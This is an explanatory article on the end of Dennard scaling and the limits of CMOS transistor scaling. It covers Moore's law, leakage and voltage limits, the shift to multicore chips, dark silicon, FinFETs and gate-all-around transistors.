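# The End of Dennard Scaling and the Limits of CMOS Scaling

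## What Moore's law, Dennard scaling and CMOS scaling each say

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors, the electrical switches from which engineers build processors and memory. From the early 1970s to the mid-2000s, chipmakers kept shrinking transistors. Each generation was cheaper per transistor, faster and, in principle, produced no more heat per unit of chip area. Then heat per unit of area began to rise, and clock speeds nearly stopped increasing, although transistor counts kept growing.

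Moore's law, Dennard scaling and CMOS scaling are different things, though writers often use the terms interchangeably. Moore's law is an observation, later an industry target, that the number of transistors on an economical chip doubles about every two years. Dennard scaling is the design rule that if a transistor's dimensions and voltages shrink together, power per unit of chip area stays constant. CMOS scaling, the engineering practice behind both, is the shrinking and closer packing of transistors in CMOS, the circuit technology that nearly all modern chips use. Because Moore's law describes a trend in cost and Dennard scaling is a rule about heat, one could end without the other, and they did not end together.

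### How a transistor switches, and why CMOS won

The standard transistor is the MOSFET (metal-oxide-semiconductor field-effect transistor). Two regions of its silicon, the source and the drain, contain added atoms that give them a surplus of electrons. The channel between them is a strip of silicon with the opposite treatment, which normally blocks current. The gate sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin insulating layer. A positive voltage on the gate draws electrons into the channel. Once that voltage passes the threshold voltage, current can flow between source and drain. Below the threshold, the transistor acts as an open switch. It has no moving parts and switches in a fraction of a nanosecond, according to *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*.

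This describes an n-channel MOSFET. A p-channel MOSFET does the opposite, conducting when the gate voltage is low and blocking when it is high. CMOS (complementary MOS) pairs the two. In the simplest CMOS circuit, the inverter, a p-channel transistor connects the output to the power supply, an n-channel transistor connects the output to ground, and one input drives both gates. Whether the input is high or low, one of the two transistors is off, so very little current flows from supply to ground except while the circuit changes state.

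Frank Wanlass and C. T. Sah of Fairchild Semiconductor presented this arrangement in 1963. According to the Computer History Museum's *1963*, CMOS was at first too slow for computers, and its first large markets were digital watches and portable instruments, where battery life mattered more than speed. Computers of the time used bipolar transistors, an older type that switches faster but takes up more room. Bipolar circuits also draw a substantial current even when nothing is switching, and Etiemble (2022), in *Technologies and Computing Paradigms*, considers this enough to explain why they disappeared from digital logic. The MOS chips that replaced them used only p-channel transistors at first, then only n-channel transistors through the 1970s. These chips also wasted power, because they used a transistor acting as a resistor in place of the complementary transistor.

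By 1978 smaller dimensions had made CMOS fast enough to compete. As designers packed hundreds of thousands of transistors onto a chip, CMOS's low power consumption became decisive because the alternatives ran too hot. Heat had therefore ended the dominance of one technology well before it became the main constraint on CMOS. The Computer History Museum's *Tortoise of Transistors Wins the Race* puts the MOS share of today's chips at more than 99%.

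### Moore's claim: how many components are cheapest

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore started from manufacturing cost. Putting more components (transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors) on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, so each becomes cheaper. But each added component also raises the chance that a defect will ruin the chip. Past some point the yield, the share of chips that work, drops so fast that the cost per component rises again. At any given time, therefore, there is one component count that gives the lowest cost per component.

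That count was about ten in 1962, as Moore recalled in the *1995 SPIE Speech*, and 50 in 1965. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore projected that it would keep doubling for another decade, to about 1,000 components in 1970, each at a tenth of the 1965 cost, and 65,000 in 1975. He had little evidence for this. The Computer History Museum's *1965* records that he drew the original line through five data points.

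Moore's forecast did not depend on smaller transistors. He calculated that 250,000 components would fit on a square inch of silicon with the tolerances already in use in 1965, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch. The obstacle was yield, which Moore regarded as a matter of engineering effort.

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, divided the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its causes in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, which together explain a 640-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", mostly the removal of wasted space between components. He expected at most another factor of four from this source, so he predicted that growth would slow by the end of the decade to a doubling about every two years.

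Moore's 1965 forecast concerned the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest, whereas his 1975 curve followed the most complex devices on sale. Popular versions of the law usually keep the growth in complexity and leave out the cost condition. That condition matters because a firm with enough money can always build a chip with more transistors. Moore made the stronger claim that putting more transistors on a chip would also make each one cheaper.

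People often mistakenly credit Moore with predicting that computer performance would double every 18 months. In an interview reproduced in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, Moore said, "I never said 18 months," and traced the figure to Dave House, an Intel colleague. House had reasoned that transistor counts would double every two years while the transistors also became faster, so performance would grow faster than the count. His figure therefore combines Moore's forecast of transistor counts with a forecast of transistor speed, and the gains in speed had a different source.

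### Dennard's claim: speed and power

*Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974), a paper from IBM, describes how to shrink a MOSFET without spoiling its behaviour. The designer divides every dimension and voltage by the same factor and multiplies the concentration of atoms added to the silicon by that factor. With a factor of 1.4, a typical step from one generation to the next, each circuit switches about 1.4 times as fast, takes up half the area and uses half the power. Twice as many circuits then fit in the same space and produce the same total heat.

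Dennard and colleagues made no claim about how many transistors a chip would carry, by when, or at what cost. Their devices were n-channel transistors for memory chips, and engineers later applied their scaling rule to CMOS. Moore had noted in 1965 that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit area, but he did not explain how to achieve this.

### One without the other

Either claim can hold while the other fails, as a hypothetical chip illustrates. The chip has one billion transistors, runs at 1 gigahertz and uses 100 watts, nearly all of it for switching. Its maker shrinks every dimension by a factor of 1.4 and puts twice as many transistors on a chip of the same size. Switching power is proportional to the number of transistors, the capacitance each one charges, the clock speed and the square of the supply voltage.

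| Chip | Transistors | Clock | Power | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old chip | 1 billion | 1 GHz | 100 W | 1 |
| Both claims hold | 2 billion | 1.4 GHz | 100 W | 0.5 |
| Moore only: supply voltage stays put | 2 billion | 1.4 GHz | about 200 W | 0.5 |
| Dennard only: processing costs 2.5 times as much per unit area | 2 billion | 1.4 GHz | 100 W | 1.25 |

In the third row, the transistors are as numerous and as cheap as Moore's law requires, but the chip produces twice as much heat. In the last row, the new transistors follow Dennard's scaling rules exactly, but each costs more than a transistor on the old chip, so there is no economic reason to move to two billion transistors.

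Something close to the third row happened in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Supply voltages stayed at 5 volts because the systems around the chips required it, while feature sizes fell from 2 micrometres to 0.5, according to the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012). Chipmakers got more transistors and accepted a higher power density.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* argues that adding transistors for many decades without Dennard scaling would eventually melt the chip. This is right if chips run at full clock speed, because power density that doubles each generation rises 32-fold in five generations. But makers can also limit the clock speed. Etiemble points out that 45-nanometre processors already ran at 3 gigahertz in 2008, and that the fastest processors in 2022 still ran at only 5 to 6 gigahertz, although their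 transistors could have switched much faster. Giving up most of the increase in speed allowed transistor counts to keep rising.

### What a process node name once measured

The industry calls each step in CMOS scaling a process node. Samuel K. Moore (2020) explains in *The Node Is Nonsense* that through the 1970s and 1980s, a node's name gave two lengths that happened to be nearly equal: the gate length, which is the distance between source and drain, and half the spacing between neighbouring metal wires. Each new node made both lengths about 30% smaller, which roughly halved a transistor's area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and doubled density.

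In the mid-1990s, makers began to shrink gates faster than wires to increase speed, so gate length no longer matched the half-spacing of the wires. Transistors at the "130 nm" node had 70-nanometre gates. Later, gates stopped shrinking while the numbers in node names kept falling, and gates became longer than the names implied. At Intel's "22 nm" node in 2011, the gates were 26 nanometres long and the half-spacing of the wires was 40 nanometres. Sources disagree on when node names stopped matching physical dimensions, partly because they check different dimensions. Intel dates the mismatch with gate length to 1997, while All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* says the names stopped matching any physical dimension at the 22 and 28 nm generation.

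Today the number in a name like "2 nm" is a label for a generation, not the length, width or spacing of any part of the transistor. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, the largest maker of chips that other firms design, put a typical modern gate at about 20 nanometres in *Moore's Law is not Dead*. Its "3 nm" process spaces neighbouring gates 45 nanometres apart, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023). If the names were literal, a move from 3 to 2 nanometres would multiply density by 2.25, the square of 3/2. TSMC reports that its "2 nm" process multiplies chip density by a little over 1.15 and gives either 15% more speed or 30% less power. "2 nm" can also mean different dimensions at TSMC, Intel and Samsung. Philip Wong, then head of research at TSMC, compared node numbers to the model names of cars in a 2019 talk that DV Hardware reported.

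### Four measures of progress

In September 2022, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, declared Moore's law dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, declared it alive and well. In much of the public argument about Moore's law, each side can choose the quantity that suits it. The four quantities to distinguish are the size of a transistor, the number of transistors per unit of area (density), the cost of each transistor, and the computing performance of the finished chip.

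Transistor size, transistor count, clock speed and performance are different measures, but for a long time there was little need to distinguish them because they all improved together. Etiemble cites Intel figures showing that between the 386 processor of 1986 and the Pentium 4 of 2003, transistor channels became 11 times shorter, transistor counts and clock speeds each rose 200-fold, and performance on a standard test rose 1,000-fold. By Dennard's rule, transistors 11 times shorter switch only about 11 times faster, so most of the increase in clock speed had to come from elsewhere, chiefly processor design.

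Since then the four have diverged:

- Transistor size has almost stopped falling: Dick James, in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, found gates only 6 nanometres closer together at "3 nm" than at "5 nm".
- Density still rises, but by about 20% per generation, according to the TSMC executive Kevin Zhang in Anton Shilov's interview *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development*, where a new node once meant a doubling.
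- Cost per transistor no longer falls as a matter of course, because each generation needs more expensive processing, and the cost drops only when density rises faster than the price of the silicon wafer.
- Computing performance still grows, but mainly because chips do more work in parallel, since the speed of a single processor core now improves slowly.

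## How Dennard scaling worked and why it ended

Dennard (1981) recalled that his scaling rule came out of a small group IBM formed in 1970 to exploit expected advances in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. According to the Computer History Museum's *1974*, Thomas Stanley of the David Sarnoff Research Center had already written a report on shrinking transistors in proportion in 1962, and the IBM group gave its first conference paper in December 1972. The full paper of 1974 worked through an example with a shrink factor of five, in which a 20-volt transistor with a 5-micrometre channel became a 4-volt transistor with a 1-micrometre channel.

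### The rule, step by step

Dennard scaling divides a transistor's length, width, insulator thickness, supply voltage and threshold voltage by the same factor, k. It also multiplies the concentration of dopant atoms by k, which keeps the depletion regions (zones with few mobile charges) around the source and drain from merging under the shorter gate.

1. **Electric field.** Field is voltage divided by distance. Both fall by k, so the field stays the same. Electrons in the small transistor therefore feel the same forces as in the large one, and the insulator is under no extra strain.
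2. **Capacitance.** The gate and the channel form a capacitor. Its capacitance is proportional to its area, which falls by k², and inversely proportional to the insulator's thickness, which falls by k. Capacitance falls by k.
3. **Current.** The current through a switched-on transistor depends on its width divided by its length (unchanged), the capacitance per unit area (up by k) and the square of the voltage above threshold (down by k²). Current falls by k.
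4. **Delay.** One transistor switches the next by charging its gate, which takes a time proportional to capacitance times voltage divided by current. The product on top falls by k² and the current by k, so delay falls by k and the clock can run k times as fast.
5. **Switching energy.** Each switch costs an energy proportional to CV², capacitance times the square of the voltage. That falls by k³.
6. **Power per transistor.** Each switch costs k³ times less energy, but there are k times as many switches per second, so power falls by k².
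7. **Power density.** The transistor's area also falls by k². Power per unit of area stays the same.

The squared voltage in step 5 does most of the work. If the supply voltage stays put while everything else shrinks, the energy per switch falls only by k, which the faster clock cancels. Each transistor then uses as much power as before on half the area. For one generation, with k = 1.4 and the old transistor set to 1:

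| Quantity | Voltage also divided by 1.4 | Voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Electric field | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Capacitance | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| Area per transistor | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Power density | 1.0 | about 2 |

The right-hand column assumes that the clock speeds up by a factor of only 1.4, although the formula in step 4 gives k², about 2, for a transistor at fixed voltage. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, assumed that the higher field would bring no extra speedup, because it also makes electrons less mobile in the channel and because stray resistance and capacitance have a growing effect. On that assumption, they calculated that two generations at fixed voltage would multiply power density by four. Current density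 in the wires would rise by the same factor, and when it is high enough, it gradually moves the metal atoms and breaks the wire.

If supply voltage and clock frequency both stay constant, power density still rises 1.4-fold per generation, because each transistor uses 0.71 of the old power on 0.51 of the old area. This increase later limited how many processor cores a chip could run at once.

### The exception in the 1974 paper

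The derivation also divides the threshold voltage by k. Dennard and his co-authors pointed out in 1974 that this does not quite work, because shrinking a transistor does not change how steeply its current falls as the gate voltage drops below threshold. A smaller transistor with a proportionally lower threshold therefore leaks more when it is off. They were concerned about memory, because a dynamic memory cell stores a bit as charge behind a single transistor, and leakage drains that charge.

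At 4 volts there was plenty of room to keep scaling despite this exception, but thirty years later there was little left. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper by Horowitz, Alon and other engineers from Stanford, Intel and IBM, traced the industry's power problem to the exception.

### Why the threshold voltage cannot keep falling

When a transistor is off, an energy barrier separates the source from the drain. The electrons in the source have a range of thermal energies, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier. The resulting current falls exponentially as the barrier rises, by a factor of e for every increase of kT/q, the thermal voltage. (Here k is Boltzmann's constant, not the shrink factor, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron.) At room temperature kT/q is about 26 millivolts, so cutting the current tenfold takes an increase of 26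 × ln 10, or about 60 millivolts.

This quantity, the subthreshold slope, contains no length or thickness, so shrinking the transistor does not improve it. Sixty millivolts is the best case. A real gate needs more for each tenfold change in current, because part of its voltage drops in the silicon beneath the channel's surface without moving the barrier. *MOS Scaling*, a 1998 paper by Thompson, Packan and Bohr in Intel's technical journal, reported slopes below 85 millivolts for the company's experimental transistors.

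Suppose a designer follows Dennard and divides a threshold of 0.35 volts by 1.4, which lowers it by 100 millivolts to 0.25 volts. With the ideal slope of 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current, leakage rises by a factor of 10^(100/60), or about 46. With a slope of 85 millivolts the factor is only about 15, but such a transistor already leaked about 50 times as much as the ideal one before the cut. Leakage flows continuously through every idle transistor, and each generation doubles the number of transistors. Thompson and colleagues put standby power at 0.01% of switching power in Intel's 1-micrometre technology and saw it approaching 10% at 0.1 micrometres.

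Lowering the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold voltage reduces switching speed. The current that charges the next gate depends on the difference between the two voltages, raised to a power between 1 and 2. With a 1.2-volt supply and a 0.3-volt threshold, the difference is 0.9 volts. Two generations of Dennard scaling should reduce the supply to 0.61 volts and the difference to 0.46 volts. If the threshold stays at 0.3 volts, the difference falls to only 0.31 volts, and the transistor switches far more slowly than it would under full Dennard scaling.

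So designers had to trade leakage against speed. For an inverter at the 90-nanometre generation, Horowitz and colleagues calculated that the most energy-efficient threshold voltage was 0.18 volts with a 1-volt supply and 0.32 volts with a 0.55-volt supply. The threshold should thus rise as the supply voltage falls, the opposite of Dennard's prescription. At the optimum, leakage energy was about 30% of switching energy. The heavy leakage of fast chips in those years was therefore partly deliberate, because a chip that leaked less would have needed a higher supply voltage for the same speed and would have used more power in total.

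### Why the gate insulator cannot keep thinning

Dennard's rule also divides the thickness of the gate insulator by k. For decades this insulator was silicon dioxide, and engineers needed it thin because a gate close to the channel can keep the drain from lowering the barrier. Across more than twenty years of Intel processes, Thompson and colleagues found that the channel was consistently about 45 times as long as the oxide was thick.

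Quantum mechanics gives an electron some probability of tunnelling through an insulator that it lacks the energy to climb over. That probability rises steeply as the insulator gets thinner, so current leaks from the gate to the channel through a very thin one. Thompson and colleagues set the limit at the thickness where this tunnelling current equals the leakage from source to drain, which was about 1.6 nanometres for a 0.1-micrometre gate at 1 volt. Factories could already make 1.5-nanometre films, so the limit came from leakage rather than manufacturing. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), a summary of a New York Times report, describes the insulator as five or six atomic layers thick at its thinnest points.

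The Intel engineers expected conventional transistors to reach these limits with the 0.13-micrometre generation, in production during 2002, and they were nearly right. By 2006 Dennard and colleagues wrote that the insulator could not be thinned further unless a new material succeeded. Chipmakers soon adopted "high-k" insulators, which give the same control in a thicker film. These reduced the tunnelling current but did not change the 60-millivolt limit, so the minimum threshold voltage stayed the same.

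### How the supply voltage came to rest near 1 volt

Chipmakers had never followed the 1974 rule strictly. In 2006, Dennard and colleagues used IBM's records to plot how the electric field in fast transistors had changed with channel length, and found that it had risen all along. Over the long run, voltage fell in proportion to the square root of channel length, so halving the channel divided the voltage by about 1.4 instead of 2. Lowering the voltage more slowly than the rule required let performance grow smoothly without a sudden rise in leakage.

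The largest departure from Dennard's rule was the period when supply voltage stayed at 5 volts. Horowitz and colleagues explain that this was possible because switching from n-channel circuits to CMOS cut a processor's power roughly tenfold, which offset the added power for four generations. Practice came closest to the rule after that, when supply voltage fell in proportion to feature size. It stayed at about 10 volts per micrometre, with 2.5 volts at 0.25 micrometres and 1.3 volts at 0.13.

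Power density still rose about 30-fold. A Dennard generation allows the clock to run 1.4 times as fast, but processor clocks doubled each generation. Designers got the rest of the increase by dividing each instruction into more, shorter steps, so that fewer transistors had to switch in sequence within a clock cycle, and by choosing faster circuits that used more power. Both changes used thermal headroom that the scaling rule had left, and larger chips added to the total heat.

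Supply voltage then stopped falling in proportion to transistor dimensions. At 10 volts per micrometre, a 90-nanometre chip would run at 0.9 volts. Dennard and colleagues give 1 to 1.2 volts for fast chips of that generation, and calculated that lowering both the supply and threshold voltages in the next generation would raise total power for the same performance. Had the industry kept dividing the supply voltage by 1.4 each generation, a 1.2-volt supply would have reached about 0.22 volts five generations later, below the 0.25 volts that Intel's engineers had estimated as the lowest workable threshold voltage.

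Manufacturing variation is a second reason to keep the supply voltage well above its floor. In the processes of 2006, leakage varied tenfold between transistors, which corresponds to about 100 millivolts of variation in threshold voltage. That difference hardly matters at a supply of 3 volts, but near 0.6 volts it determines whether a circuit is fast or slow. Dennard and colleagues estimated that a chip without this variation could do the same work at the same speed with half the energy. The problem was worse in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor chip, where random variation already made cells unstable at low supply voltages.

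### Tejas, the clock-speed plateau and the move to several cores

The end of Dennard scaling changed Intel's product plans in May 2004. The company's Pentium 4 line depended on ever higher clock speeds. On 7 May, Intel dropped the planned successor, code-named Tejas, and a related server chip, Jayhawk, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Intel drops products, refocuses on "dual core"* (2004). It shifted its effort to dual-core chips, which carry two complete processors on one piece of silicon, and planned to ship them in 2005.

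Accounts differ on why Intel cancelled Tejas. An Intel spokesman said that engineering or manufacturing difficulties had not caused the decision, according to IT World Canada, and that the company had found it could bring the dual-core designs forward. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* attributed the decision to persistent trouble making high-frequency chips at 90 nanometres and to their power consumption. Ten days later John Markoff of The New York Times, in a report quoted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits 'thermal wall' with inefficient microprocessors* (2004), wrote that Intel had publicly acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall", and that some of its major rivals had already chosen the multi-processor course. In the same report, Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, said, "Classical scaling is dead." The spokesman's denial may be literally true, since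 Intel could perhaps have manufactured Tejas. But according to press reports, both cancelled chips drew even more power than the hot-running Pentium 4 that Intel had launched earlier that year, and a chip that buyers cannot cool is hard to sell.

Clock speeds levelled off at once. They rose by about 37% a year between 1986 and 2003, but by only 4 or 5% a year from 2008 to 2022. The industry's 2003 roadmap had forecast that they would keep rising steeply.

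Two slower cores can do more work than one fast core on the same power. A circuit can run at a lower voltage if it runs more slowly, and its power is proportional to frequency times voltage squared. Lowering a core's frequency and voltage by 20% each therefore cuts its power to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half, of the original. Two such cores use about as much power as the original and do 1.6 times the work. For their 90-nanometre inverter, Horowitz and colleagues found that an extra unit of speed took about 60 times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts.

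Extra cores speed up a program only if its work can be divided among them. Under Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Programmers also have to write software to use the extra cores, whereas faster clocks had sped up existing programs without any changes.

Even under good assumptions, later scaling offered smaller speed gains than the 1974 rule had. In 2006, Dennard and colleagues projected that going from 65 to 32 nanometres would allow four times as many processors in the same total power, each about 32% faster, if engineers could control the variation between transistors. Under the 1974 rule, those two generations would have made each processor twice as fast.

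### Whether it ended in 2004, in 2007 or by degrees

Writers date the end of Dennard scaling anywhere from 2004 to 2007, and much of the disagreement comes from using different measures. The slowdown appeared first in supply voltage. Horowitz and colleagues place it at the 130-nanometre generation, or at 180 nanometres, in about 1999, for the fastest processors. The balance between leakage and switching power reached its turning point at 90 nanometres, in production around 2004. Dennard and his co-authors singled out this generation, and Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues followed them in *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (2013), writing that Dennard scaling stopped there. In products, the turning point was Intel's cancellation of Tejas in 2004 or the arrival of its dual-core chips the year after. The Shape of Code puts the halt at 2007, which is harder to defend because Dennard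 himself was describing the stalled voltage in July 2006.

Dennard scaling broke down gradually in physical terms. Leakage grew by a steady multiple per generation, the electric field had been rising since the 1970s, and the exact rule describes at most the decade or so after the 5-volt era. The commercial change was abrupt. For years designers had made up for the shortfall with bigger heat sinks and a larger power budget, but around 2004 chips became too hot for that to continue, and a plan built on clock speed had to be abandoned within months. "About 2005" is a fair date for the end as long as it refers to when these remedies stopped being enough.

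### Dark silicon

Using multiple cores did not remove the remaining 1.4-fold rise in power density per generation. With voltage and clock both frozen, a chip of fixed size and power can run only 1/1.4, or 71%, of its transistors at full speed after one generation of shrinking, 51% after two, and 18 or 19% after five. Engineers call the part that must stay off "dark silicon" and use "dim silicon" when the whole chip runs at reduced speed instead.

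Early multicore chips matched this calculation. According to lecture slides from Simon Fraser University, core counts were expected to rise from 4 at 65 nanometres to 16 at 32 nanometres, but reached only about 8. They grew by a factor of about 1.4 per generation, while the transistor count alone would have allowed 2. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, extended the calculation from 28 nanometres to 5 and found that 80% of the chip would be dark silicon within the original power budget, close to the result of five steps of 1.4.

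The best-known forecast is *Dark silicon and the end of multicore scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011), revised for a wider readership in 2013. It combined three models. The first projected how transistors would improve from 45 to 8 nanometres, in an optimistic version taken from the industry roadmap and a conservative one. The second used 20 Intel and AMD processors to find the least power and area a core needs for a given speed. The third assembled such cores into chips resembling either ordinary or graphics processors, and searched about 800 designs for the best one on each of 12 highly parallel test programs. The forecast held chip area constant and power at 125 watts.

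With the optimistic transistors, more than half of the chip was dark at 8 nanometres, a generation expected in 2018. The best designs ran 7.9 times as fast as those of 2008 with the optimistic transistors and 3.7 times as fast with the conservative ones. Doubling performance every generation, as the industry had come to expect, would have made them 32 times as fast.

Power was only part of the cause. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues counted as dark all the area that the best design left unused, including area where another core would have fitted the power budget but added no speed. When they raised the budget from 125 to 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs still sped up no more than tenfold, because too much of their work ran in sequence. In the optimistic case, the ideal chip had 442 cores, but 35 cores gave 90% of its speed. They named limited parallelism as the largest contributor to the gap.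 They did not predict that anyone would sell half-dark chips, and thought smaller chips were more likely.

The forecast is hard to judge because it assumed fixed power and chip size, and chipmakers kept neither fixed. Power budgets grew, and Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip for highly parallel computation, draws up to 700 watts. According to Semiconductor Engineering, designers avoid large powered-down areas by building smaller chips or by splitting a product into several small ones (chiplets), each made in the process that suits it. The forecast's general direction holds up better, since general-purpose processors have not doubled in speed every generation, and parts of most large chips sit idle or run slowly at any given moment.

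Much of that idle area has turned out to be useful. A phone chip contains separate circuits for radio, video, photographs and graphics, and nobody needs all of them at once. If only a fraction of the transistors can be on, it makes sense to build many specialised circuits and switch on whichever one fits the task. A circuit designed for a single job can use as little as a thousandth of the energy that a general-purpose processor would need for it. The saving shrinks when the job needs a lot of data from memory, because fetching the data often takes more energy than computing with it. Dark silicon thus gave chipmakers a reason to keep adding transistors that they could not all run at once.

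## How transistor density kept rising after 2005

Supply voltage had stalled near 1 volt, but factories could still print smaller transistors. Where shrinking alone no longer improved performance, chipmakers changed the transistor's materials and later its shape, an approach engineers call equivalent scaling.

Equivalent scaling is a series of separate fixes, unlike Dennard's single rule, which engineers could reapply in every generation. Each fix addresses a particular weakness, takes years of research and delivers much of its benefit only once. None removes the 60-millivolt limit on the subthreshold slope, so none restores constant power density. Kuhn (2009), an Intel engineer, said that classical scaling had ended at the 130-nanometre node "and nobody noticed". New materials raised performance from the next node on.

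Two approximate formulas show what engineers could repair:

- **Current when on** is proportional to µ × C × (W/L) × (V − V_T)^a. Here µ is mobility, the ease with which charge moves through the channel, C is the gate's capacitance per unit area, W and L are the channel's width and length, V is the supply voltage, V_T is the threshold voltage and a lies between 1 and 2.
- **Current when off** is proportional to 10^(−V_T/S), where S is the subthreshold slope.

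With V and V_T nearly fixed, a faster transistor needs a larger µ, C or W, and a less leaky one needs S closer to 60 millivolts.

### Strained silicon and high-k insulators

Strained silicon raises mobility, which had fallen as electric fields and doping rose. Stretching the silicon crystal along the channel lets electrons move more easily, and compressing it does the same for holes, the gaps left by missing electrons, which carry the current in a p-channel transistor. Intel put both kinds of strain into production in 2004, in its 90-nanometre process. It filled the source and drain of p-channel transistors with silicon-germanium, whose atoms sit further apart than those of silicon, so they compress the channel from both ends. It covered the n-channel transistors with a film that stretches the channel lengthwise.

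Other companies tried stretching the silicon in two directions. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*, an essay that Tahir Ghani of Intel and colleagues adapted from a 2024 conference paper, rates Intel's approach far better for both performance and manufacturing. This judgment comes from Intel's side, but every major foundry now uses the technique. Strain gave more current at the same voltage but did not improve the gate insulator, which was already only a few atomic layers thick.

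Engineers can raise the gate's capacitance without thinning the insulator by choosing a material with a higher permittivity, the capacity to store charge in an electric field. Hafnium-based insulators have roughly five times the permittivity of silicon dioxide. A 5-nanometre film of such a "high-k" material therefore gives about the same control over the channel as 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide, and far fewer electrons tunnel through it.

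Intel brought high-k insulators into production in 2007, at 45 nanometres, after about a decade of development. It also switched from heavily doped silicon gates to metal ones. In a silicon gate, a thin layer next to the insulator loses its mobile charge and acts as extra insulator, which does not happen in metal. To protect the new materials from the hottest manufacturing steps, Intel built a temporary gate, finished those steps, then replaced the temporary gate with metal. According to Ghani and colleagues, Gordon Moore called the new insulator and gate materials the most significant change to the transistor since the 1960s.

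High-k insulators cut the leakage through the gate, but leakage between source and drain grew worse as channels became shorter.

### FinFETs and gate-all-around transistors

In a short channel, the drain's electric field reaches the source and lowers the energy barrier there. The threshold voltage then falls as the drain voltage rises, and the transistor leaks current. For decades engineers countered this with thinner insulators, heavier doping and shallower source and drain regions. By about 2010 those measures were no longer enough for flat transistors.

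Kuhn (2012), in *Considerations for Ultimate CMOS Scaling*, uses a simple formula for the distance λ that the drain's field reaches into the channel:

λ = √( (ε_Si / (N × ε_ox)) × T_ox × T_Si )

Here ε_Si and ε_ox are the permittivities of the channel and the insulator, T_ox and T_Si are their thicknesses, and N is the number of sides of the channel that the gate covers. A transistor largely avoids the problem if its channel is at least about six times as long as λ. Suppose the silicon is 8 nanometres thick, the insulator is equivalent to 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide, and ε_Si is three times ε_ox. With a gate on one side, λ is 4.9 nanometres, so the channel must be at least about 29 nanometres long. The minimum falls to about 17 nanometres with three sides covered and 15 with four.

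In a FinFET, the gate covers three sides of the channel, which is a thin upright slab of silicon called the fin. Intel put FinFETs into production at 22 nanometres in 2011. A rival design kept the transistor flat and used a silicon layer less than 10 nanometres thick on top of an insulator. Kuhn found that these transistors carried less current than FinFETs.

Besides allowing a shorter channel, the fin gives more channel width in the same chip area, because current flows along both sides and the top. In Kuhn's example, a fin 50 nanometres high and 10 wide has 110 nanometres of channel width. With one fin every 40 nanometres, that is 2.75 times the width of a flat transistor in the same area.

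Third, FinFETs reduced the variation between transistors that had kept supply voltages high. The fin's shape controls leakage, so the channel needs almost no doping, which removes most of the variation caused by the random number and position of dopant atoms. Holt (2016), the head of Intel's manufacturing group, reported in the address *Moore's Law* that FinFETs had reversed the worsening trend in threshold variation. The better control also let SRAM work at a lower voltage.

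FinFETs left three problems. A transistor must have a whole number of fins, so designers cannot adjust its strength finely. The gate also sits very close to the source and drain contacts, and the unwanted capacitance between them grows as the distance shrinks. Kuhn estimated that such parasitic capacitance already made up about 70% of the load that transistors in a typical product have to charge, and thought it might be the hardest problem for future transistors. Finally, the fin's base joins the silicon below it, and current leaks through there because the gate cannot reach it.

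A gate-all-around transistor closes that last path. Its channel is a stack of thin horizontal silicon sheets, and gate material surrounds each sheet on all four sides. Kuhn's formula predicts only a modest gain from the fourth side, a channel about 13% shorter. The comparison of transistors from the 3-to-5-nanometre generations in All About Circuits' *Nanoscale SCE* shows larger gains elsewhere:

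| Property | FinFET | Gate-all-around |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold lost per volt on the drain | 60–80 mV | 30–45 mV |
| Subthreshold slope | 75–85 mV | 65–70 mV |
| Leakage | 1 | about one quarter |
| Current when on | 1 | about 1.3 |

Stacking several sheets in the same area provides the extra current. Designers can also make the sheets wider or narrower, instead of being limited to whole numbers of fins. Samsung was the first to produce gate-all-around transistors, at its "3 nm" node in 2022. Intel and TSMC followed in 2025.

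The subthreshold slope is now within 5 to 10 millivolts per decade of its limit, so better gate control can't lower it much further. Holt pointed out that transistors with new channel materials, such as germanium or carbon nanotubes, are still MOSFETs, and that this will eventually limit how far the supply voltage can fall.

### Power wiring on the back, and stacked transistors

Until 2025, all the wiring of a mass-produced processor sat above its transistors. Power entered at the top and passed down through more than a dozen layers of increasingly narrow metal. Narrow wires have high resistance, so the supply voltage drops along the way. Near the transistors, power wires also take up space that signal wires need.

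Backside power delivery moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer. The factory builds the transistors and signal wires, turns the wafer over, grinds away most of the silicon and connects thick power wires to the back. This reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors but changes the transistors themselves very little.

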